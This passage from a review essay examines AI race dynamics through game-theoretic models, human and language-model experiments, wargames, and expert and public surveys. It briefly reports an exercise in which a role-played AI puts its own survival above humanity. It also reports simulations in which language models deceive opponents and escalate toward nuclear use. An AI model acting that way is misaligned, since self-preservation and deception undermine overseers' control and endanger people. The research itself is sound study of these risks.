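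These are weak grounds for leaving AI developers unregulated, mainly because "welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, while the case for regulating AI usually starts from harm to everyone else. In the 20% example, two unsafe developers gain 20 between them, so an expected harm to outsiders of more than 20 in the same units would reverse the conclusion. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the rival, but it still leaves out harm to people outside the race. The cut-offs for short races stayed the same in that version, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has no prize left to lose.

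The innovation zone also depends on how much speed is worth. The model measures payoffs per round, so winning in two thirds of the time makes the prize 1.5 times as valuable. If developers cared only about the size of the prize, two unsafe developers facing a 20% risk would get the equivalent of 40 each instead of 60, and both would prefer safety.

Part of the result for long races seems to come from an inconsistency. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe rival is itself unsafe in every round but the first, but in the payoff formulas it earns the unsafe income without any risk of a setback. If it bore the same risk as its rival, it would spread only when that risk was above 50%, the same range in which safety is better for both. The conclusion still holds under stricter monitoring. If half of all unsafe work is detected, always being safe spreads at every level of risk, because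 a safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. With a risk below 33%, the developers would still earn more if both were unsafe.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this family of models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. Laboratories can also share safety benchmarks, test one another's models or agree to share extraordinary profits. The race game's formulas imply that, at a 60% risk, safe play would spread if the loser received more than a third of the prize.

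### Sanctions, promises and well-connected developers

A sanction strong enough to work in the dilemma zone can be wasteful elsewhere. For example, a penalty that destroys 45% of an unsafe winner's prize is just enough to make safe play spread when the risk is 60%. When the risk is 20%, unsafe play spreads anyway, and the penalty only cuts each developer's payoff from 60 to 33. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) added sanctions and rewards to the race game and found that rewarding safe developers is less likely to lead to over-regulation than punishing unsafe ones.

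A regulator that does not know which zone it is in could let developers choose whether to promise safe development, then sanction those who break the promise, as in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Developers in a low-risk race can decline to promise and carry on. Letting them decline is a weakness if the harm falls on outsiders, because developers then have no reason to promise either.

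In the basic game, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed up to 1,024 players on networks. On a regular grid, where every player has the same number of rivals, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where a few players have many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe play fell markedly in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on its best-connected members.

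This advice fits the broad AI industry, where thousands of firms compete in overlapping markets. It is less useful at the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete directly with one another and the network is close to the basic game. Inequality in the study also refers only to how many rivals each player has, and leaves out the gaps in capability that matter so much in the models of Armstrong and others.

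### People play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the game. The results supported neither of their main preregistered hypotheses. The first was that players would choose safety more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that a player's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play.

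The researchers recruited strangers online and paired them. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company that moved 1 step per round if it was safe and 1.5 if it was unsafe, with the same round payoffs as in the main example above. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever had taken the most steps won a bonus of 100 units, worth £2. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and a winner who did lost all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

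| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted a clearer difference there. Unsafe play was more common in that version than in the other two. The difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that controlled for pairing, nationality and other characteristics. The three versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of nationalities, so it is hard to attribute the gap to risk alone.

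The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Consider a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe. A player that makes only safe moves ties and gets 59 units. If it instead makes one unsafe move, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole bonus, at only one ninth of the maximum risk. Its expected payoff is then 109 units in the 10% version, 103 in the 60% version and 99 in the 90% version, so getting slightly ahead is very tempting in all three. A player who understood this would have had little reason to behave differently at 60% and 90%, at least at the start.

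After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the paper emphasises these exploratory results. The clearest is that players tended to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. For a player who had just been safe, in a roughly level race, the coefficient is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time.

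The association was weaker in the preregistered analysis. The coefficient was 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Because that analysis gives each pair its own baseline, some of the larger figure may come from differences between pairs, such as two bold players ending up together, rather than from one player reacting to the other.

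The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), but this effect was significant only with an adjustment for the player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to more unsafe play. Trailing players may also be unsafe for reasons other than fear of falling behind. A loser cannot suffer a setback in this game, so a player who expects to lose can collect the higher unsafe income at no risk.

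Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong imitation (β = 2), the model predicts a switch to conditional safety at the highest risk, which did not happen in the experiment. The model fit best with β = 0.01 and 5% random switching. At that β, a player would copy someone earning 50 units more only 62% of the time. Because earnings matter so little in the best-fitting model, it is weak evidence that competition produced the behaviour.

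The experiment still supports one of the theory's assumptions, that many people cut corners when a competitor does. It cannot show how large the effect would be among executives with billions of dollars at stake. It also does not test whether people avoid cutting corners when one company's accident would ruin everybody, because each player risked only their own earnings.

### Experiments in which everyone can lose

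Climate researchers have run experiments in which everyone in a group can lose money together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design, each person could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had not paid in. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

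If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each person would keep €20 for certain. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €36 in the 10% version, €20 in the 50% version and €4 in the 90% version. Reaching the target is clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Even then, one person's money is wasted unless the others pay too, so the game is a six-player trust dilemma.

About half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but most groups across the three versions failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, people paid more when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst result, because they paid nearly the full amount and got no protection.

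These groups had advantages that AI developers lack. After each round, everyone saw what the others had paid, so nobody could cheat in secret, and everyone knew exactly how much was enough. Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium predictions about a shared hazard likewise assume that firms know where the danger begins. Half the groups failed even with these advantages, which is a reason for caution about any agreement that relies on a shared fear of disaster.

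Uncertainty about the threshold makes the problem harder. Suppose each of ten developers would lose 100 in a disaster and gives up 2 for each unit of restraint it supplies. If the group knows it is one unit short, a developer that supplies the unit gives up 2 to avoid losing 100. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range of 100 units. One more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the developer that supplies it. Because that is less than the 2 it gives up, each developer waits for the others, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

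Barrett and Dannenberg tested this reasoning with groups of ten in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the threshold, the fear of crossing it was usually enough to make them cooperate, even if they were unsure how bad the loss would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. The second case is probably more relevant to AI, since nobody knows how capable a system must be to become uncontrollable. The results also suggest that an agreed limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, could be easier to keep than a general promise to stay out of danger. But such a limit restores the trust dilemma only if crossing it has a consequence as certain as the loss in the experiment.

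Later experiments changed other conditions. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), some players did not know exactly when the game would end, which led them to reciprocate more but also made outcomes more polarised. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, some groups of 3, 7 or 11 people could exchange very simple messages, and this reversed their inaction. The result is encouraging for diplomacy, but governments, unlike these students and volunteers, have intelligence agencies that may advise them to distrust what they hear.

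In all of these experiments, participants pay to prevent a loss, and none offers a prize for being first. No experiment described here combines a shared catastrophe with a race, the situation that most worries AI strategy researchers.

### Language models play the race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers may want to use language models as stand-ins. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by having seven commercial models play the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han. Five are cheaper, faster versions that their makers offer alongside larger models. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people.

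The table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds. Pham and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each population to predict its later choices from five facts about the race. The last column shows how much of the predictive weight fell on the rival's previous move.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on the rival's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
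| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but was unsafe less than half as often. The figure for Claude Opus 5's response to its rival is misleading because the model was unsafe almost every time in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version. Its rival was a copy of itself, so the rival's last move mostly showed which version they were playing.

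People also varied far more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 showed two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. Some of this gap comes from the study's design, since 60 runs of one system against itself will vary less than 340 different people. A researcher who used several models together would get more variety, but would have no reason to expect each pattern to be as common as it is among people.

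The study also tested whether a model could follow the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff for a round without error, but testing only its knowledge of the rules would have overstated how well it understood the game. It correctly worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37% of the time, updated the state after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time.

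These checks used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven whose choices the study compares. They are good evidence that a model can play plausibly without keeping track of the game, but they show little about whether Claude Opus 5 does so. Whether the seven models understood the game remains an open question.

The small model's choices also changed when the same game was presented differently. In one test, Pham and colleagues told the model the immediate consequences of each move, which it could have worked out itself. Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. In another, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in several different stories. They compared play under each story with play under a plain description of the game, and found differences in six comparisons when P meant safe,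 one of them 34 percentage points, but in none when Q meant safe. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers had not fully separated the choice of letters from other differences between runs, and the model had failed the comprehension test for this version.

The models were even easier to steer with an instruction. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. A researcher who gives models "realistic" personalities may therefore be choosing the result in advance.

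The results were no clearer in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results give little support to Han and colleagues' prediction that unsafe play becomes more common with more competitors, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

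Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people when estimating how often real competitors would cut corners. They are more useful for rehearsing an experiment. Before anyone pays 471 participants, for example, a few hundred cheap runs could reveal that one unsafe move wins the whole bonus. If companies start letting AI agents make development decisions, those agents' behaviour will matter in its own right. Researchers would then need to first confirm that the model can follow the situation, and then test the exact model and instructions that a company uses. The same precautions apply when researchers use language models to simulate international crises.

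## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Wargames give players more freedom than the race game, where they choose only between safe and unsafe development. Wargame players can try almost anything, from bribing a rival's engineers to blockading Taiwan, and a referee decides what happens. A tabletop exercise is a wargame played as a discussion, usually over a few hours. The largest wargames can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

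Organisers write a starting scenario and give each player or team a role and goals that may conflict with those of other players. The exercise is played in turns, each representing a period of time. Players announce what they want to do, the referee (often called a facilitator) decides whether it works, and the result becomes the starting point for the next turn. In the debrief, players explain what they were trying to do and often discover that they had misread one another.

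### A game of Intelligence Rising

In 2017, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

There are usually four teams. Two play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers two years:

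1. The teams negotiate. Each then picks two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others.
2. All teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep some choices secret even afterwards.
3. The facilitator resolves everything at once, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.
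4. New AI products create problems such as disinformation. If nobody deals with them, a score for global stability falls.

The top of the tree is "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, the facilitator determines whether it is safe, usually by rolling dice. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and all the teams can lose together.

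### What players did

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but put most of their own research into capability and left safety until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many players knew the arguments for caution. The game was nearly over by then, so the players had little to lose by going ahead.

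Some teams paused before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that would have paced from the start may race once they are far beyond what safety research can handle.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat of such attacks to deter the leader, but it did not do so in these games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues were more worried about war afterwards. But Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend settling in advance what would provoke an attack, and players improvising over an afternoon are unlikely to have done that.

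Players agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Deals that players drafted hastily near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes. The most successful agreements included strict verification and came after years of game time spent building trust. The game's ending may explain some of this, because nobody can punish a team that cheats on the last turn.

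Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team, without being told to. American companies, by contrast, bargained with their government, for example by agreeing to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources, and more often acted without its knowledge. Even in partnerships with the government, they often kept the final decision on deployment. If real companies behave this way, models that treat each state as a single decision-maker, such as Roussel and colleagues', will fit China better than the United States.

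### How far to trust these patterns

The patterns come mostly from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth author gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then answered three broad questions, including which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and the group sorted the answers into clusters. This produced twelve recurring themes, whose frequency is mostly described in phrases such as "in quite a few games" rather than counts.

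The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Of the other 38, four were for AI companies and 26 were for think tanks, charities, students or people on courses. None of the in-person games took place in China, and the players came mainly from the United States and Europe. The observation that "China" took safety at least as seriously as "the United States" is therefore mainly evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

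Some of the findings were also partly built into the rules. The designers made companies outpace any government that did not act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually lagged behind. Facilitators made American attempts to nationalise a company pass extra tests, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts, and the study then lists easier nationalisation in China among its patterns. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a similar ruling at a game in Paris. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That may be correct, but it was the moderator's opinion, and the players did not test it.

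Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and their study is still useful as a collection of possible outcomes. Players showed, for instance, that a team could lead the race for years and lose its advantage in one turn because it had neglected computer security. Anyone planning for a long lead should consider that possibility, however often it occurred.

### Exercises for governments

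RAND runs shorter exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players advise the US president during a crisis. The players come from government, research and industry. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 people per run.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion.

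The players disagreed about the same payoffs that the modellers disagreed about. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, taken fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. All the players needed to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

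These results show how a group of advisers might divide, but not how a rival would respond, because everyone in the exercise is on the American side and China appears only in the scenario. A group that recommended an understanding with China could not find out whether China would accept one.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with more senior players. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. A competitor then released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so pressuring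 FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

The officials found that acting against the developer would mean admitting their own government's failure and damaging a company it regarded as a national asset. They also had to rely on that company's account of how dangerous its model was. They spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis because they had no agreed definition of one. These findings are useful because the players hold the kind of job the exercise is about, and because a government can act on the findings without knowing how likely the scenario is, for example by agreeing in advance on a threshold for a national crisis.

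In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a participant plays the AI, a role that the other exercises leave to the facilitator or the script. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Other participants played a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

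AI progress in the exercise follows the group's forecast, *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. Players can explore what to do if that forecast is right, but they cannot test it. The dice also decide much of the outcome before anyone makes a choice. As Adler points out, a human player cannot come up with the plans a superintelligence would, so an exercise in which people defeat the AI is weak evidence that they could do so in reality.

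### Language models as players

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring language models for analysis and planning, so researchers have tested how the models behave in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models lead invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

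Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, whereas Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be more aggressive. Both say that small changes to the scenario affected what the models did. The models in these two studies are now several generations old.

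Payne had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent did not know it was an accident.

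The models often tried to deceive each other. Threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but the models showed little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that scholars call the nuclear taboo. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but never made concessions or withdrew. But the rules always produced a winner, which may have made any concession look like a defeat.

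Payne emphasises the effect of deadlines on who won. The table shows how many games each reported win rate is based on, leaving out three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The reversal would matter for AI if governments came to see the arrival of AGI as a deadline. But the evidence comes from a handful of games, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

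Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave up interaction to collect far more data. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario described the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of actions shown in random order.

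In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Across all eight models, most of the nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. Three chose them more often when the scenario included added sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

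All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers to only 44% of prompts. But on a third of the prompts, fewer than four of the five answers matched, so treating a single answer as a model's consistent choice would often be wrong.

These scenarios all involve military crises or nuclear policy rather than a race to build AI. They are better evidence about the risks of taking advice from a language model than about what a president or chief executive would do, especially since models were a poor substitute for people in the race game.

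### Can exercises do more than suggest possibilities?

Exercises are good at exposing what a model or a set of rules leaves out. Players of Intelligence Rising kept fighting over computing power, and after one of them asked for rules to represent it properly, the designers added some. Exercises can also expose gaps in a government's plans, as when the European officials found that they had no definition of a crisis.

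Nobody knows how to convert wargame results into the probabilities of real events. If a treaty collapsed in 30 out of 40 games, that rate would reflect those particular players, rules and referees, not the chance that a real treaty would collapse. A commenter on the forum post *Wargaming AGI Development* doubted the value of AI wargames because they are much more speculative than military ones, but suggested that running many scenarios might help.

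Organisers have two main replies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues present their game mainly as a way to teach people and explore plausible futures, which does not require accurate probabilities. They add that they deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, to surprise the players, and that this pace turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates. This suggests that exercises can prepare people for events they consider unlikely. But one lucky choice about speed does not make the rest of the game accurate, and the claim that playing changes people's beliefs still rests on the facilitators' impressions. A separate study using surveys and interviews was under way when the paper was written.

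The other reply is to repeat the exercise with several groups. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, cover four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, and Predd and colleagues cover six runs of theirs. If several groups get stuck at the same point, one forceful player is unlikely to be the reason. But repetition doesn't correct for assumptions in the scenario itself, because every group receives the same ones.

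A controlled version would randomly assign groups to exercises that differ in only one respect. For example, half the groups might negotiate an AI treaty that provides for inspectors and half a treaty that doesn't, and researchers would compare how many groups in each half cheated. If 50% cheated without inspectors and 25% with them, researchers would need about 58 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If each game lasted as long as a game of Intelligence Rising, this would take more than 500 hours of play.

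None of the exercises with human players described here made such a comparison, but a large organisation could make one. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports running hundreds of simulations. If about 120 of them had used the same scenario with opposing teams, and differed only in whether inspectors were randomly assigned to be present, they could have shown whether inspectors change how people behave in the exercise. Researchers would still have to argue that governments would react in the same way.

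## Surveys of experts, officials and the public

In the models above, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is, how much it wants to win, and whether it expects its rival to hold back. Strategists can't observe these beliefs and motives directly, so they ask about them in surveys. The most important people to ask are executives and senior officials, but they rarely answer questionnaires. Most surveys therefore cover AI researchers or the public, who may influence those leaders but have different information and incentives.

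### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

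One question in the 2024 survey was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. In the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so a small shift in opinion was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

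Nonresponse is a bigger problem. If everyone who didn't respond would have put the risk below 10%, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 5%, not 51%. That is implausible, but researchers who worry about extinction may well be more willing to answer a survey about it. The most important researchers for a strategist are those at frontier AI companies. Portfolio also notes that they are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less in these venues than they used to.

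AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, notes that the survey's organisers asked about extinction or something similar in four ways. In 2023 one version had a median of 10% and the others 5%. This is good evidence that no single phrase produced the result, but rewording a question cannot correct for who chose to answer it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of this kind of selection. People who came to an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Some of the difference from the AI Impacts figures may come from changes to the question, which specified "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges as answers.

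It also matters whether researchers bring up the danger themselves. In the AI Impacts survey, 46% considered a powerful AI with badly chosen goals a cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the easier spread of false information. Portfolio mentions another study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can still think first of deepfakes when asked such a question.

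AI Impacts also asked which worldwide pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower progress got 34% each, and 29% preferred the current pace. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Because the question was about a worldwide pace, respondents could choose slower progress without worrying that a rival would pull ahead. Most of these researchers did not prefer joint restraint in late 2024, although many proposals for agreements assume that everyone would prefer it if they could trust one another.

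### Forecasting panels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds so that they could reconsider their first estimates. They placed competitive dynamics among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years, which supports the main premise of AI strategy research. They also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But the examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. These estimates are therefore weak evidence of how likely the experts thought an irreversible disaster was.

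The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey round from April and May 2026, which included a question about when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These differences matter for governance because people who expect that level of ability in 2037 will think there is far more time to negotiate than those who expect it in 2028.

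The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected how it described one result. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario. The institute restored the original wording after a critic objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The two are different. If every expert were certain that 23 out of 100 panelists would choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though no expert expected most of the panel to choose it.

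### Whether Americans would accept a slowdown

The best-known figure comes from a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans in it believe superintelligence "should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable". Three polls from 2026 asked about related choices. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* presents a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers 3,488 adults. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives results for the 2,064 American adults in a poll Public First conducted for Politico.

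| Pollster | Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 (published) | Should superintelligence wait until it is demonstrably safe? | 64% yes |
| Change Research | April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China? | A majority yes |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | How important is it for the US to lead the world in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
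| Public First | September 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

The 64% figure is weak evidence for a moratorium. To disagree with the survey's statement, a respondent has to accept building superintelligence before anyone knows it is safe. The statement also doesn't mention China, so someone who would want to race if China did could still agree with it. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the figure, but that poll dates from May 2023 and asked a different question, finding that 61% of Americans thought AI poses risks to humanity.

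When Public First gave respondents a real alternative to a pause, support for pausing fell below half. Even that level of support may have been raised by the timing of the interviews, which took place from 13 to 15 September, just after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. Offering a middle option can also change the results. The AI Policy Institute offered one in an earlier poll of 1,040 Americans, and its director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that voters overwhelmingly wanted development to continue with guardrails and did not see stopping as an option.

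Change Research asked the question closest to the strategic problem, because it mentioned what a country could lose by being careful while a rival is not. But the question was about stricter rules, which are a much smaller sacrifice than a moratorium. Losing a lead is also easier to accept if you think your country doesn't have one, and many Americans may not think theirs does. Pew Research Center found that 36% believe China is already ahead in AI and only 12% believe the United States is.

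Pew's results can be reported as either weak or strong public support for American leadership in AI, since 43% of respondents call it extremely or very important and 77% call it at least somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 to 10 and concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race.

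The same voters seem less cautious about AI when a question mentions foreign competition. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% told Public First they wanted a pause in AI development and 40% wanted it to continue. But according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, nearly half of these Trump voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks.

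### The missing experiment

Most campaigners for a pause want the major powers to pause together. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, who both reject America stopping alone. A poll that asks about "a pause" without mentioning other countries therefore groups people who would support only a joint pause with people who would stop regardless of what China did.

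A survey experiment could separate them. Pollsters would tell a random half of respondents that China had agreed to pause and that inspectors had confirmed it, and tell the other half that China was still racing. If support was 50% in one group and 40% in the other, about 390 people in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A poll the size of Public First's American sample could detect a gap of about six points. The experiment would cost far less than running more than a hundred wargames to test the effect of inspectors, though it would measure opinions instead of behaviour.

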